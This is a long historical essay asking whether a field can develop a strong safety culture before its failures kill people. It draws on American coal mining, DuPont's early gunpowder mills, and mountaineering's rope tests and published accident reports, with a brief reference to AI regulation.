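# Can a field develop a strong safety culture before its failures kill people?

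## What the question asks and how history can answer it

"Safety rules are written in blood" is a common saying in hazardous trades. It means people take a danger seriously only after it has killed someone. American miners have a version that refers to miners' blood, according to History News Network's *Why Miners Are Cynical About the Prospects for Reform*. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, called aviation's lessons "bought with blood" in Control Global's *Lessons From a Landing on the Hudson River*.

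Coal mining in the United States fits the saying. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968, and Congress passed a coal mine safety act in 1969. Two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people in 1976, and Congress passed a broader act in 1977. Accidents at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines killed 19 miners in 2006, and Congress passed the MINER Act that year. Main (2011), then head of the federal mine safety agency, reviewed this sequence in *MINER Act* and observed that stronger laws seem to come only when miners die in large numbers.

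The saying can mean that no field builds a strong safety culture until its failures have killed people, which would make deaths necessary. It can also mean that a strong safety culture follows once enough people have died, which would make deaths sufficient.

American coal mining suggests that deaths are not enough to produce a strong safety culture. At Sago, in January 2006, miners who had survived an explosion died of carbon monoxide poisoning behind a makeshift barricade. The labour secretary promised that it would never happen again. That May, as History News Network recounts, three miners at Darby survived an explosion, put on the same model of breathing unit as the Sago miners and also died of carbon monoxide poisoning. The MINER Act followed within weeks, yet 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010. The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997)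 that a bad accident can produce dramatic conversions to safety, but that these are too often short-lived.

The claim that deaths are necessary is harder to judge, and it matters most to fields that have had few deaths. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company, whom Russell did not name, had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell adds that the executive expected no government action before such a disaster. This is a second-hand report of one person's forecast about governments, not engineers. Still, most AI failures so far have been recoverable, meaning that people could repair or reverse the damage and try again. If deaths are necessary, such failures will not be enough to produce a strong safety culture.

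### Safety culture and the origin of the term

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation or field treats hazards when safety competes with speed or cost. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) points out that an airline could be perfectly safe only by not flying, so what matters is how much weight safety gets against other goals. A whole field can have such a culture too. An earlier National Academies report noted that professions such as engineering often have distinctive cultures.

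The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) advisory group of nuclear safety experts introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the review meeting held after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. The group did not fully define the term until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". Reason, who dates the idea to 1980, complained that this describes an ideal without the means of reaching it. Rival definitions have multiplied since. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal.

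The term "safety culture" came out of the Chernobyl accident, which was due in large part to faulty hardware. When more information emerged from the Soviet Union, the IAEA's advisers moved the emphasis of their conclusions from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. They also discussed failings in regulation and management across the Soviet nuclear industry. The sociologist Susan Silbey has noted that a broken safety culture became a familiar explanation for technological failures from the 1990s onwards, and that sociologists who study disasters tend to be sceptical of it.

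Their scepticism matters to the question of deaths because judging a culture by whether accidents have happened makes the saying impossible to test. A test needs a measure of culture that does not depend on how many people have died.

### Hudson's ladder

Patrick Hudson of Leiden University, who worked with the oil company Shell, developed one widely used scale of safety culture. The sociologist Ron Westrum had earlier sorted organisations into three types: those that hide information, those that may ignore it, and those that actively seek it. Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* extended this into a scale with five levels. The descriptions below condense a longer table that he published for the oil and gas industry in *Safety Culture*.

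| Rung | How the organisation behaves |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Cares mainly about not being caught; collects only the safety data that the law requires |
| Reactive | Acts after each accident, holds the workforce responsible for failures and rewrites procedures to prevent the last one |
| Calculative | Has systems, statistics and many procedures, but few checks on whether anyone uses them |
| Proactive | Managers go looking for problems and pay for improvements before an accident |
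| Generative | Safety is part of ordinary work; the workforce demands information and stays uneasy even when nothing goes wrong |

Calculative and proactive organisations are easy to confuse because both work with a lot of data. Hudson said in an interview for Safe Work Australia that a calculative organisation is still waiting for something to happen. He equates the generative rung with high-reliability organisations, which run complex, hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected.

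Hudson also argues that an organisation probably cannot skip stages on the ladder. A proactive organisation needs the systems that a calculative one builds, and a jump from pathological straight to calculative looks unlikely too. If that is right, every organisation that starts at the bottom must pass through a stage at which accidents drive its safety work. This comes close to assuming that deaths are necessary, but accidents need not be fatal and can happen to somebody else. Hudson also allows that an organisation can drive its own early progress, although legislation usually does. The no-skipping rule rests on logic and experience in one industry, and a field that started with proactive habits would refute it.

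Organisations can also slip back to a weaker safety culture, and Hudson names success as a frequent cause. When accidents fall, managers conclude that they have solved the problem and let the effort lapse. A safety culture that developed in response to deaths can therefore weaken as deaths become rarer.

### Four signs of maturity

The ladder describes whole organisations, and historical evidence is rarely complete enough to place a nineteenth-century factory on it. Four narrower signs are easier to look for.

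- People seek hazards in advance. The IAEA's advisers wanted workers to ask, before starting a job, what could go wrong and what the consequences would be.
- People report and study near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a timely correction.
- People can stop work, and do. At a nuclear plant, this includes delaying a restart for safety reasons and having managers support the delay.
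- Rules hold under pressure, and outsiders check them. Bonuses that depend on output alone are a bad sign, and so is an inspector who depends on the industry.

Near-miss reporting is perhaps the most revealing of these, because it depends on people volunteering evidence against themselves. Reason attributes its success in aviation to trust. American pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The scheme received more than 30,000 reports in 1995.

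An organisation can imitate all four signs. The IAEA's advisers expected every nuclear organisation to read their description and reply, "But this is what we do already". Questionnaires do not settle whether the signs are genuine. When the US aviation regulator surveyed its own safety office in 2023, 37% of staff responded, and the National Academies think such surveys capture only the surface of a culture. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, call the survey approach ad hoc and self-fulfilling, and would instead compare what an organisation says with what it does. For past organisations, conduct is usually the only evidence available.

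### Technique, institution and practice

The question "When did this field become safe?" often has three answers, decades apart. The first is when somebody invents a safety technique, the second is when an institution such as a legislature, an insurer or a professional body requires it, and the third is when people follow it in their daily work, even when it is inconvenient.

By 2006, devices that could send messages through rock to miners underground were about 20 years old. Mines in Australia and Canada used them, and one had helped to save lives in a Utah mine fire in 1998. Yet History News Network reported that only 30 American coal mines required them. Engineers learned little from the deaths at Sago that they did not already know, but the deaths changed what Congress was willing to demand. Even then, progress was slow, and five years later Main wrote that wireless communication and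 tracking systems were "finally" going in.

After the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, European regulators began to require a safety case, a document in which a company sets out its hazards and how it controls them. According to Hudson, companies left most of these documents unused once they were written. It took the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into it, to revive the safety case as something companies were supposed to use.

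The saying could therefore be true of institutions but not of techniques. An inventor only has to imagine an accident to devise a precaution, but a legislature that wants to require the precaution has to overcome the objections of everyone who would pay for it.

### Whose deaths, and how many at once

Some deaths also lead to more change than others. *Injury experience in coal mining, 1968* counts 311 deaths in American coal mines that year, 87 of them in two disasters. Smaller accidents killed the other 224 miners, which was close to an ordinary year's total; 222 died in all of 1967. The Farmington disaster, which caused a quarter of the 1968 deaths, was what led to the 1969 act.

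MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the federal mine safety agency, lists 396 deaths in 1954 and 289 in 1962. The number of miners fell faster than deaths did, so the death rate rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 per thousand. By 2025 it was about 0.13 per thousand. Cecil Roberts, testifying for the miners' union, said deaths had fallen dramatically since the 1969 act, though the act's effect is hard to separate from that of changes in machinery and mining methods. The figures show that hundreds of deaths a year, one or two at a time, could continue without the death rate falling. Road traffic is a familiar modern example. The National Safety Council quotes David Teater, formerly its transportation expert, as saying that crashes killing 100 airline passengers every day would ground the airlines, while the same losses on the roads have gone on for decades.

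A field can also learn from deaths elsewhere. Vicarious learning means learning from accidents in other organisations or fields. Shell took its safety principles in the 1980s largely from the chemical company DuPont, and Hudson links them to a marked drop in Shell's injury rate in 1986, two years before Piper Alpha. Two facts weaken the example. Part of the industry's later improvement came from moving injured workers to lighter duties so that they lost no working days, and offshore oil had already had its own disasters, including the loss of 123 people on a Norwegian platform in 1980. Even so, Shell was improving before Piper Alpha, which is usually credited with the change.

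An organization can fail to develop a strong safety culture even after people die in its own accidents or in those of others. Reason notes that the world's airlines fly similar aircraft with crews trained to similar standards, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was 42 times higher on the worst carriers than on the best. National wealth must explain some of that gap, but Reason attributes most of it to safety culture, even though all the airlines could have read the same accident reports.

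### The selection problem

Each claim is open to a different kind of counterexample.

| | Strong safety culture develops | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| People have died | Fits both claims | Counts against sufficiency |
| Nobody has died | Counts against necessity | Fits both claims |

History is a poor guide to the lower left of this table. Disasters produce inquiries, trials and books. A disaster that somebody prevented may leave a line in a maintenance log. Nearly four weeks after Sago, a fire trapped 72 miners in a Canadian potash mine. They retreated to a sealed refuge stocked with oxygen, food and water, and rescuers brought all of them out unharmed 26 hours later. For anyone who wants to know how to keep trapped miners alive it is the more useful event of the two, and it is much the less famous. A list of well-known safety reforms will therefore favour the saying even if it is false.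 (Whether earlier deaths lay behind the Canadian refuge is a separate matter, and one would have to trace the history of the refuge to find out.)

Old and dangerous trades create a further bias. When hundreds of miners die every year, any reform follows fatal accidents, whatever prompted it, so the sequence alone is very weak evidence that reform required deaths. The evidence is stronger where people knew of a hazard, had a workable precaution and ignored repeated near misses, then acted within months of a fatal accident and cited it as their reason. It is stronger still if cheaper technology, lawsuits or union pressure cannot explain the timing.

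The best evidence that a field doesn't need deaths to develop a strong safety culture would be rules, reports or designs that date from before its first deaths, together with signs that people followed them even when that meant giving something up. A clean record would not be enough, since a careless field can be lucky for a long time. Luck may even make it more careless, as people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. James Reason thought that data on near misses could keep people wary when nothing bad had happened, and that perhaps nothing else could. A field that took its precautions from another field's fatal accidents would refute the claim that a field must have deaths of its own first, but not the broader claim that someone, somewhere, had to die.

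## Gunpowder mills, 1802 to 1931: precautions built before the first deaths

Nineteenth-century gunpowder makers pounded or ground saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal together, pressed the mixture, broke it into grains and dried it. A spark at almost any stage could set it off. Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, a French immigrant, began building a powder works on the Brandywine, near Wilmington, Delaware, in 1802. His firm became the chemical company DuPont, from which Shell later took its safety principles. The works had several precautions in place before its first fatal explosion in 1815, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that a strong safety culture develops only after deaths.

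The fullest account of these precautions is *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*, by Klein, a company engineer. He quotes many early letters, but he also relies on a 1995 book, *Industrial Safety is Good Business*, and wants to show that the company valued safety from the start. The archive at the Hagley Museum, which now occupies the mill site, holds some less flattering material.

### How the layout directed a blast

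In a plan from about 1801, du Pont asked for enough land beside the stream to put the buildings at "prudent distances from each other". He wanted the stamp mill, where heavy pestles pounded the ingredients, to stand behind high, thick walls, far from everything else. He also wanted the graining mill isolated, because it always contained finished powder and needed workers inside.

The surviving mills also have three thick stone walls, while the fourth wall, facing the river, and the roof were light timber. When powder burned inside, hot gas built up until the timber gave way. The gas then escaped through the gap, which relieved the pressure on the stone walls and sent most of the blast and wreckage over the water. A historic buildings survey quoted in Towns and Nature's *Wilmington, DE* (2023) compares the effect to "firing a colossal mortar" in the least harmful direction. The survey describes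 an 1822 mill with stone walls about three feet thick and heavy buttresses opposite the timber side, where the recoil would be strongest.

This did very little for anyone inside the mill. It was meant to stop one explosion from setting off the next, which protected the workers in neighbouring buildings and the owner's capital.

### Rules on paper and at the mill door

Du Pont also had rules about who could work in the mills. His son Alfred described two of them, which he dated to the founding of the works, in an 1843 letter that appears in Hagley Museum's *Powder Workers, 1820-1860*. New men did outdoor jobs, usually for one or two years, before they could enter the mills, and the firm would not hire anyone who had worked in another powder mill.

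On 1 January 1811 du Pont wrote seven rules for the workforce. The manuscript has so many corrections that Hagley Museum's *DuPont Safety* (2016) takes it to be a first draft. According to DuPont's *At our core* (2019), the rules kept strangers out of the powder yards and banned tobacco, alcohol, "disorderly fun" and sharp metal objects that might strike a spark, and anyone who turned up drunk lost his job.

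Klein reports the most striking rule, a notice at the mill door, signed by du Pont, that barred employees from a new or rebuilt mill until a member of "top management" had personally run it. The rule is a good one because the person who declares a machine safe is the first at risk if it isn't. It is also the hardest rule to date, because Klein takes the wording from the 1995 book, and "top management" doesn't sound like a phrase from the early 1800s. Alfred's letter is better evidence for the habit behind the rule. He wrote that he and his brothers were the real superintendents of the mills and spent several hours in them every day.

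### The explosions of 1815, 1818 and 1820

The works had been running for about 12 years when an explosion in 1815 killed nine men. Two of them were brothers, Richard and Patrick Dougherty. Hagley Museum's *The du Ponts* reproduces an 1818 ledger page recording pension payments to Richard's widow.

A far worse explosion followed on 19 March 1818. Du Pont's daughter Eleuthera, who was 11 at the time, later wrote an account that William Hulbert du Pont reprints in *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills*. Shortly before the explosion, the man who ran the glazing mill heard a strange noise in the machinery. He stopped the mill and told the superintendent that it needed repair. The superintendent, who had been drinking, accused him of laziness and ordered him to start it again. The man obeyed, but said he would tell du Pont, who was away, as soon as du Pont returned. The superintendent had barely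 reached his front door when the mill blew up and killed the four men working there.

The explosions then spread from building to building until the magazine, where the firm stored finished powder, exploded too. In all, 34 people died. Du Pont's wife, Sophie, never fully recovered from her injuries, and the family house needed three months of repairs.

Eleuthera wrote more than 40 years later, and her father had heard about the quarrel from a workman who overheard it, so some details may be embellished. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry* also attributes the explosion to a foreman's drinking, but it dates the ban on alcohol to after the explosion, not to 1811. If the company's date is right, the firm had already banned alcohol but could not make its own superintendent obey. The glazing-mill worker had noticed a fault, stopped work and reported it, but nobody on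 site that morning had the authority to overrule the superintendent.

Du Pont investigated and dismissed the superintendent, and Alfred took charge of that yard. Only three workers were willing to restart the mills still standing, so the firm broke its rule against hiring from other powder makers.

In 1820 another mill exploded, and nobody was hurt. Du Pont told a customer in Virginia that it had been "a fair experiment" because the blast had not spread to any other part of the works. He added that "the whole of our mills are now constructed on that safe plan." The word "now" implies that at least some of the mills that blew up in 1818 lacked the complete design, even though the 1801 plan called for distance and thick walls. Du Pont was also reassuring a customer, who would have wanted to know that supplies were secure.

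The later record partly supports him. William du Pont gives the museum's count of 288 explosions and 228 deaths at the Brandywine works from 1804 to 1921. About four in five of the explosions killed nobody, and none after 1818 killed as many as 34 people. Yet roughly 185 of the deaths came after the rebuilding. A chain of explosions killed 18 workers in 1847, according to American Heritage. In 1890, seven buildings holding about 150 tons of powder blew up in quick succession, killing 12 people, including an old woman and a baby in the workers' houses nearby. The works grew a great deal over the century, so these totals cannot show how the risk to each worker changed.

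### What du Pont had learned in France

Du Pont learned his trade in the French state powder service, which the chemist Antoine Lavoisier helped to run. On 27 October 1788, an experiment at the service's factory in Essonnes caused an explosion that killed two people. Bret (1994), in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*, found that du Pont took his mathematics examination at the end of that month and was due to start as a full student on 13 November.

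The experimenters were trying to make a stronger powder by replacing saltpetre with potassium chlorate. Roth's *Chlorates* describes a mortar and pestle that workers turned by a crank, whose shaft passed through a barrier of thick planks. Lavoisier insisted that everyone stay behind the barrier while the mill was running, and then the party went to breakfast. On the way back, Le Tors, who was one of the service's administrators, walked ahead to the mortar with the factory director's sister, and both died when it exploded. The two workers who had stayed behind the barrier survived.

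Du Pont almost certainly heard the news. The course included several months of practical training at Essonnes, and students had to write a report on the construction of powder mills.

He certainly knew of a much larger disaster. On 31 August 1794 the powder factory at Grenelle, in Paris, exploded and killed about 600 people. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records that new methods had recently raised its daily output of saltpetre more than fourfold. In a business plan of 1801, du Pont wrote that a "horrible accident" at a French powder works would long frighten off anyone tempted to copy the new French methods without understanding them. (The English translation puts the accident at Grenoble, which is almost certainly a slip for Grenelle.)

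The same document shows that the layout came from France. Du Pont wrote that the French had for nearly 25 years built their powder works so that fire would not spread after an accident. He complained that a new works in Philadelphia had ignored this precaution and that a single explosion would destroy all of it. He was criticizing a competitor, but he was also crediting the French with the principle. It is unclear whether a particular accident prompted the French design, but Europeans had been making gunpowder for centuries by then, and it is hard to believe that no deaths had influenced it.

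### Owners who shared the danger

Du Pont raised seven children in a house overlooking the mills. The company now says he chose to live there to share his workers' risk. In his own plan, he gave a more practical reason, that the director should be able to see the whole plant from his windows. Either way, the owners knew the hazards unusually well and had an unusually strong reason to care about them.

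The owners were in real danger themselves. Du Pont's father died in 1817 after helping to fight a fire at the works. In 1857 du Pont's son Alexis was clearing a building for repairs when an old powder box struck a stone wall and caught fire; he and five others died. Du Pont's grandson Lammot died in 1884 at a nitroglycerin plant in New Jersey. A cousin thought Lammot had stayed with a fuming tank longer than he normally would have because he wanted the result of an experiment. Sharing the danger evidently did not stop the owners from taking chances.

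Another family death hastened the company's complete switch from pounding powder to grinding it under rollers, which was much safer. The company had first used rollers in its Brandywine mill of 1822, but it was still pounding powder in some stamping mills in 1874, when one in Pennsylvania exploded and killed Lammot's nephew, William Kemble. Lammot then closed the rest, more than 50 years after the company began using rollers.

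DuPont was less careful when the people at risk were strangers. Philadelphia required incoming gunpowder to go to a city magazine. Hagley Museum's *The Dangers of Transporting Powder* records that DuPont at first sent powder to merchants secretly by wagon, and labelled boxes on ships as books or glass. It stopped by the 1820s, partly for fear of being caught and partly for fear of an explosion. Its wagons kept passing through the middle of Wilmington until 31 May 1854, when three carrying 450 kegs of powder blew up, killing the drivers and two bystanders. The city then banned gunpowder from its streets, and the company built its own road and wharf to bypass the city.

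This contrast is perhaps the best evidence that living beside the mills mattered. The family built granite walls where its own children slept while disguising the cargo it sent past other people's homes.

### From family supervision to safety commissions

By the early 1900s DuPont was expanding into dyes, paints and plastics, and its heads could no longer spend part of each day in every mill. In 1911 it set up safety commissions, first for high explosives and then for other departments. They issued rules on operating methods, standard construction drawings, inspections and injury reports, and collected them in an indexed code book. In 1913 the commissions of three departments met for more than two weeks and produced 300 recommendations. A central Safety Division followed in 1915. It reviewed construction projects while they were still being designed, and it preferred to remove a hazard rather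 than guard against it.

Klein reports that the company's death rate fell from 5.66 per million hours of work in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931. For people working 2,500 hours a year, those rates equal about 14 and 0.2 deaths per thousand workers a year. The 1910 rate was nearly eight times the rate in American coal mines in 1962.

The commissions were not responsible for all of this decline. DuPont added paint and plastics factories to its powder mills, which would have lowered its average death rate even if no mill had become safer, and the Brandywine works closed in 1921. A single year is also an unreliable baseline. Progress was uneven, with an explosion on the Brandywine killing 30 people in November 1915, four years into the programme. Still, the company's injury rate fell by at least 90% between 1913 and 1931, and a change in the mix of products seems unlikely to explain all of that drop. In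 1933 a DuPont safety manager circulated a letter headed "Accidents Are Increasing", warning that past successes would not prevent future accidents. An explosion in 1965 forced the company to rethink its approach again.

### Where each precaution came from

| Precaution | In place by | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Spaced buildings and thick walls | 1802 | French practice, so probably other people's deaths |
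| Long wait before new men entered the mills | 1802, by Alfred's account | Foresight |
| Written rules of conduct | 1811 | Foresight, perhaps helped by French training |
| Weak river wall on every mill | 1820 | French principle, applied throughout after the firm's own deaths in 1818 |
| Powder wagons out of Wilmington | After 1854 | Deaths in the street, then a city ban |
| No more stamping mills | After 1874 | A safer technique, then a death in the family |
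| Safety commissions and design reviews | 1911 to 1915 | A century of the firm's own deaths, and growth beyond family supervision |

DuPont therefore counts against the claim that an organisation must suffer deaths of its own before it takes precautions. Du Pont paid for extra land and thick walls more than a decade before anyone died in his mills. But he already knew of French disasters, so the case does not refute the broader claim that a field's failures must kill people first. It is also a better example of early safety technique than of early safety culture. In 1818 the works had walls, spacing and written rules, but a workman who stopped a faulty machine still had to restart it if his superintendent told him to.

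## Mountaineering, 1864 to today: rope tests, the Matterhorn and published accident reports

Most mountaineers choose to take the risk, and they can turn back without a superintendent's permission. The sport took shape in the Alps in the mid-nineteenth century, when prosperous British visitors hired local guides to take them up unclimbed peaks. Some of these visitors founded the Alpine Club in London in 1857, and it had 290 members by 1865, according to Porter's *After the Matterhorn*.

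### The rope tests of 1864

Climbers on snow and ice tied themselves together so that if one fell, the others could hold him. In 1864 the Alpine Club appointed a committee to find out which ropes would hold a falling climber. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Ropes, Axes, and Alpenstocks*, which members heard on 5 July, describes nearly a hundred experiments on ropes from the best London makers.

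The committee distrusted the usual measure of a rope's strength, the dead weight it could support, because that measure assumed a gradual load. Most good light rope could support far more dead weight than a climber would ever hang on it, but a man who falls into a crevasse loads the rope with a jerk. The committee therefore tested its ropes by dropping weights on them.

In the first trial, a weight of twelve stone (76 kilograms), about that of a light man with his equipment, fell five feet. The energy of the fall was about 1,140 joules. Every plaited rope broke, and so did many carefully made twisted ones. Some committee members had been using such ropes with "perfect and most unfounded confidence".

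Only four ropes passed, all from Buckingham and Sons of Bloomsbury, and one of those failed in harder tests. The other three, made of Manila hemp, Italian hemp and flax, held a weight of fourteen stone (89 kilograms) falling eight feet (about 2,130 joules). All three broke when the same weight fell ten feet (about 2,660 joules). The committee concluded that no rope light enough to carry could withstand that fall.

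A motionless weight hanging on a rope pulls only with its own weight. A falling weight has also gained energy, which the rope must absorb as it stretches. The less the rope stretches, the harder it pulls. The committee reckoned that fourteen stone falling eight feet strained a rope about as much as a dead weight of two tons, or 23 times the weight that fell. That estimate would be right if the rope stopped the fall in about a quarter of a metre.

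Knots weakened the ropes. A rope that held fourteen stone over eight feet broke if it had a knot in it, and the committee had to pad the knots at the ends with leather, linen or waste rope. It printed diagrams of the knots that weakened a rope least, and one of a bad knot "in order that no one may imitate it".

The club sent all this to every member, and Buckingham marked the approved rope with a red thread. For 1864, this was an impressive effort to look for hazards, but it came after the first deaths. The committee explained its interest in sudden jerks by citing "some lamentable accidents", which were almost certainly fatal. It gave members excellent information about ropes but declined to say when they should use one at all.

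### The Matterhorn, July 1865

A year later, on 14 July 1865, seven men made the first ascent of the Matterhorn, and four of them died on the way down. The party consisted of the English illustrator Edward Whymper; three other British climbers, Charles Hudson, Lord Francis Douglas and Douglas Hadow; the French guide Michel Croz; and two guides from Zermatt, Peter Taugwalder and his son.

Edwards pieced together what happened in *The Ropes in the Matterhorn Accident of 1865*, using Whymper's accounts and the testimony at the official inquiry. Whymper had brought about 600 feet of rope of three kinds: the Alpine Club's Manila, a thicker rope that he thought at least as strong, and old sash line, which he meant to cut up and leave tied to rocks.

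Before the descent, Croz roped himself, Hadow, Hudson and Douglas together with Manila rope. The elder Taugwalder then tied himself to Douglas with sash line. Whymper was more than 100 feet away, sketching the summit, and he stayed behind to leave the party's names in a bottle. When Whymper caught up, Douglas asked him to tie on to Taugwalder, fearing that Taugwalder couldn't hold a slip alone.

Soon afterwards Hadow slipped and knocked Croz over, and they pulled down Hudson and then Douglas. Taugwalder threw his arms round a rock. The sash line snapped in mid-air between him and Douglas, and the four men below it fell to their deaths. Whymper asked for the broken end and saw, to his horror, that it was the weakest of his three ropes.

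Whymper later wrote that more than 250 feet of better rope had been lying unused. Edwards shows that this was unfair to Taugwalder, since Whymper had 150 feet of it at the summit and one length of Manila had probably gone back to Zermatt. But Edwards estimates that the four men in front had used only about 78 of the 100 feet of Manila, which should have left enough for Taugwalder. The party could also have waited a few minutes for Whymper.

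Taugwalder told the inquiry that the Manila had been too short and that he had believed the sash line was sound. He added that the falling men might have broken a strong rope too. The 1864 tests give this some support, because the club's best ropes could not hold one heavy man falling ten feet. However, the men on the Matterhorn were sliding down a slope rather than falling freely. A rope that held might also have dragged the other three off the mountain.

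The right rope might have saved nobody, but the accident is still a clear case of people not acting on what they knew. The club had shown a year earlier how badly ropes differed, and Whymper knew which of his was weak, but nobody checked the knots and ropes before the party set off. The climbers had also talked of fixing a rope to the rocks on the hardest part of the descent, but nobody did it. Whymper admitted that he wasn't sure he had thought of it again.

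The deaths caused a sensation in Britain. *The Times* asked why "the best blood of England" should waste itself on inaccessible peaks, and Porter found the press unanimous in condemning the sport. This criticism pressed climbers to stop rather than to climb more carefully. The club's membership stalled for some years and then reached 432 by the end of 1879. In 1870 eleven people died together on Mont Blanc, and hardly anyone noticed because France and Germany were at war.

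That year the Reverend A. G. Girdlestone published a book about climbing without guides, in which he said he used the same rope season after season, "though it certainly becomes weaker". A Mr Grove, probably the F. C. Grove who had been secretary of the rope committee, reviewed the book and found nothing to admire in his methods, and a bad review was about the strongest penalty the sport could impose.

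### From hemp to nylon

Climbers kept using the ropes of 1864 for decades. A handbook from the 1920s, reprinted in part in One Hundred Mountains' *First steps to climbing (6)* (2025), still recommended only the club's Manila rope, "made originally by the late John Buckingham". Wright and Magowan (1928) saw no advance in knots since a club report of 1892, and some decline.

Many people died climbing. *Alpine Accidents in 1899* counted 32 deaths in one season and called the rise in accidents a "terrible record". *Accidents in 1931* (1931) records the death of a young climber from Strasbourg whose rope had broken.

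The next big advance came out of the Second World War. While testing ropes for mountain troops, Arnold Wexler, an engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards, met Richard Leonard, a west coast climber. Together they made the first mathematical analysis of a climbing fall, according to the American Alpine Club's *Arnold Wexler, 1918-1997* (1998).

Wexler (1950), in *The Theory of Belaying*, set out the argument. Suppose a climber of weight *W* falls a distance *H* before a rope of length *L* comes tight, and the rope then stretches by *x*. The fall releases energy *W*(*H* + *x*). If the far end is fixed and the rope behaves like a spring, it absorbs ½*Px*, where *P* is the greatest tension. The tension also equals *kx*/*L*, where *k* measures the rope's stiffness. Combining these gives:

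*P* = *W* + √(*W*² + 2*kWH*/*L*)

The tension in the rope therefore depends on the ratio of the fall to the length of rope, *H*/*L*. A long fall on a long rope strains it no more than a short fall on a short one if the ratio is the same. Even with no slack, when *H* is zero, the tension reaches twice the climber's weight. The worst case is a leader who falls from directly above the belayer, the person holding the rope. The leader then drops twice the length of the rope, so *H*/*L* is 2.

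Wexler calculated that a 150-pound climber would snap a knotted half-inch Manila rope by falling about a quarter of its length. Nylon, which stretches more, would hold until the fall reached about 1.34 times the rope's length. Neither could hold a leader's worst fall if the belayer fixed the rope to a rock, and drop tests with a concrete dummy confirmed this for Manila.

Wexler's remedy was the dynamic belay, in which the belayer lets the rope slide under control so that friction absorbs most of the fall's energy. If the belayer lets out rope equal to a third of the fall, the tension stays near four times the climber's weight. He encouraged climbers near Washington to practise by catching a 150-pound dummy called Oscar.

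Until then, the rule was that a leader must never fall, because falls were usually fatal. Wexler's obituary credits the new belay with undermining that rule and starting a new climbing ethic. Better protection presumably let people try routes on which they expected to fall, so harder climbing offset some of the gain in safety. This is not obviously a failure for a sport, but it means a death rate can stay level while technique improves a great deal.

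Some of the committee's 1864 lessons still needed repeating almost a century later. The American Alpine Club's *Climbing Rope Tests* explained that manufacturers measured strength with a slow pull on spliced rope, which did not come close to how climbers used it. *Climbing Ropes* (Microys, 1977) describes a study of how ropes deteriorate, which the club began in 1974 with the international climbing federation, the UIAA. The federation also has a standard for dynamic ropes, so climbers no longer have to rely on a maker's word or a red thread.

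### The American accident reports

The American Alpine Club voted on 4 October 1947 to set up a safety committee in response to deaths in North America and Europe. Accidents had killed 11 climbers in North America since June, and four other people had nearly died. The club's *The Need for a National Mountaineering Safety Program* (1948) called this a "harsh warning". Ferris (1990), in *The First Twenty-Seven Years*, recalls that the club's president had also noticed a wave of accidents in Europe and expected one at home.

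Its purpose was to learn why accidents happened, "with no intent to criticize persons involved". Benjamin Ferris, a doctor who joined in 1948 and did most of the work on the reports from 1952 to 1973, explains that early reports often lacked basic facts, so the committee drew up a questionnaire for the people involved in the accident or the rescue. If they offered their own analysis, the committee published it. When a victim and the rescuers disagreed and Ferris thought neither side was objective, he printed both accounts.

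People very rarely refused to take part, and when they did, the committee sometimes counted the accident in its tables without describing it. The club asked for candour without threatening punishment, much as NASA later did with pilots and anaesthetists did with operating theatre incidents. It also helped that no one sued over climbing accidents in the early years.

The first report left out near misses that good training had kept from becoming accidents, for lack of space, but later reports included some. In 1953 a nylon sling failed and caused an accident, and tests then showed that knots in nylon work loose under repeated strain because the material is so elastic. The American Alpine Club's *Accidents in American Mountaineering* (1954) added two near misses. In one, a leader in the Shawangunks, in New York State, had just finished a pitch when his rope fell away because the knot had come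 undone. Nylon had solved an earlier problem but created a new one, which climbers this time heard about within months.

The same report gives the committee's counts for its first seven years:

| Year | Deaths | Reported accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 11 | 15 |
| 1948 | 15 | 28 |
| 1949 | 9 | 17 |
| 1950 | 8 | 30 |
| 1951 | 4 | 18 |
| 1952 | 14 | 35 |
| 1953 | 13 | 23 |

The death counts through 1953 do not show that the reports were saving lives, although the counts up to 1951 might have suggested it. The committee recognised that, with an average of 10 or 11 deaths a year, chance alone could produce swings of this size. It also pointed out that the ascents of Annapurna and Everest had drawn in beginners, and that reporting was patchy.

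It needed the number of days people spent climbing. It asked the clubs, but about a quarter replied, and it judged their answers too weak to use. Rough estimates for 1954 to 1956 later suggested that climbers had accidents about as often as people in other sports, but died more often.

Ferris believed the reports had taught people to climb more safely, but he conceded, "Data to support this is almost impossible to come by." The best evidence he could offer was that clubs kept using them in training. European clubs copied the format, and cavers borrowed the questionnaire. This is good evidence that climbers valued the reports, but it doesn't show whether the reports saved lives. Judged by its conduct, though, the field has published its own mistakes every year since 1948, a habit that many industries lack.

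### What maturity means when people accept the risk

Deaths alone are an even poorer measure of safety culture in mountaineering than in industry. A factory owner who tolerates a known hazard imposes it on the workers, while a climber may accept one because they want the summit more than the extra safety. Climbing also cannot be rid of all risk of death without becoming a different sport.

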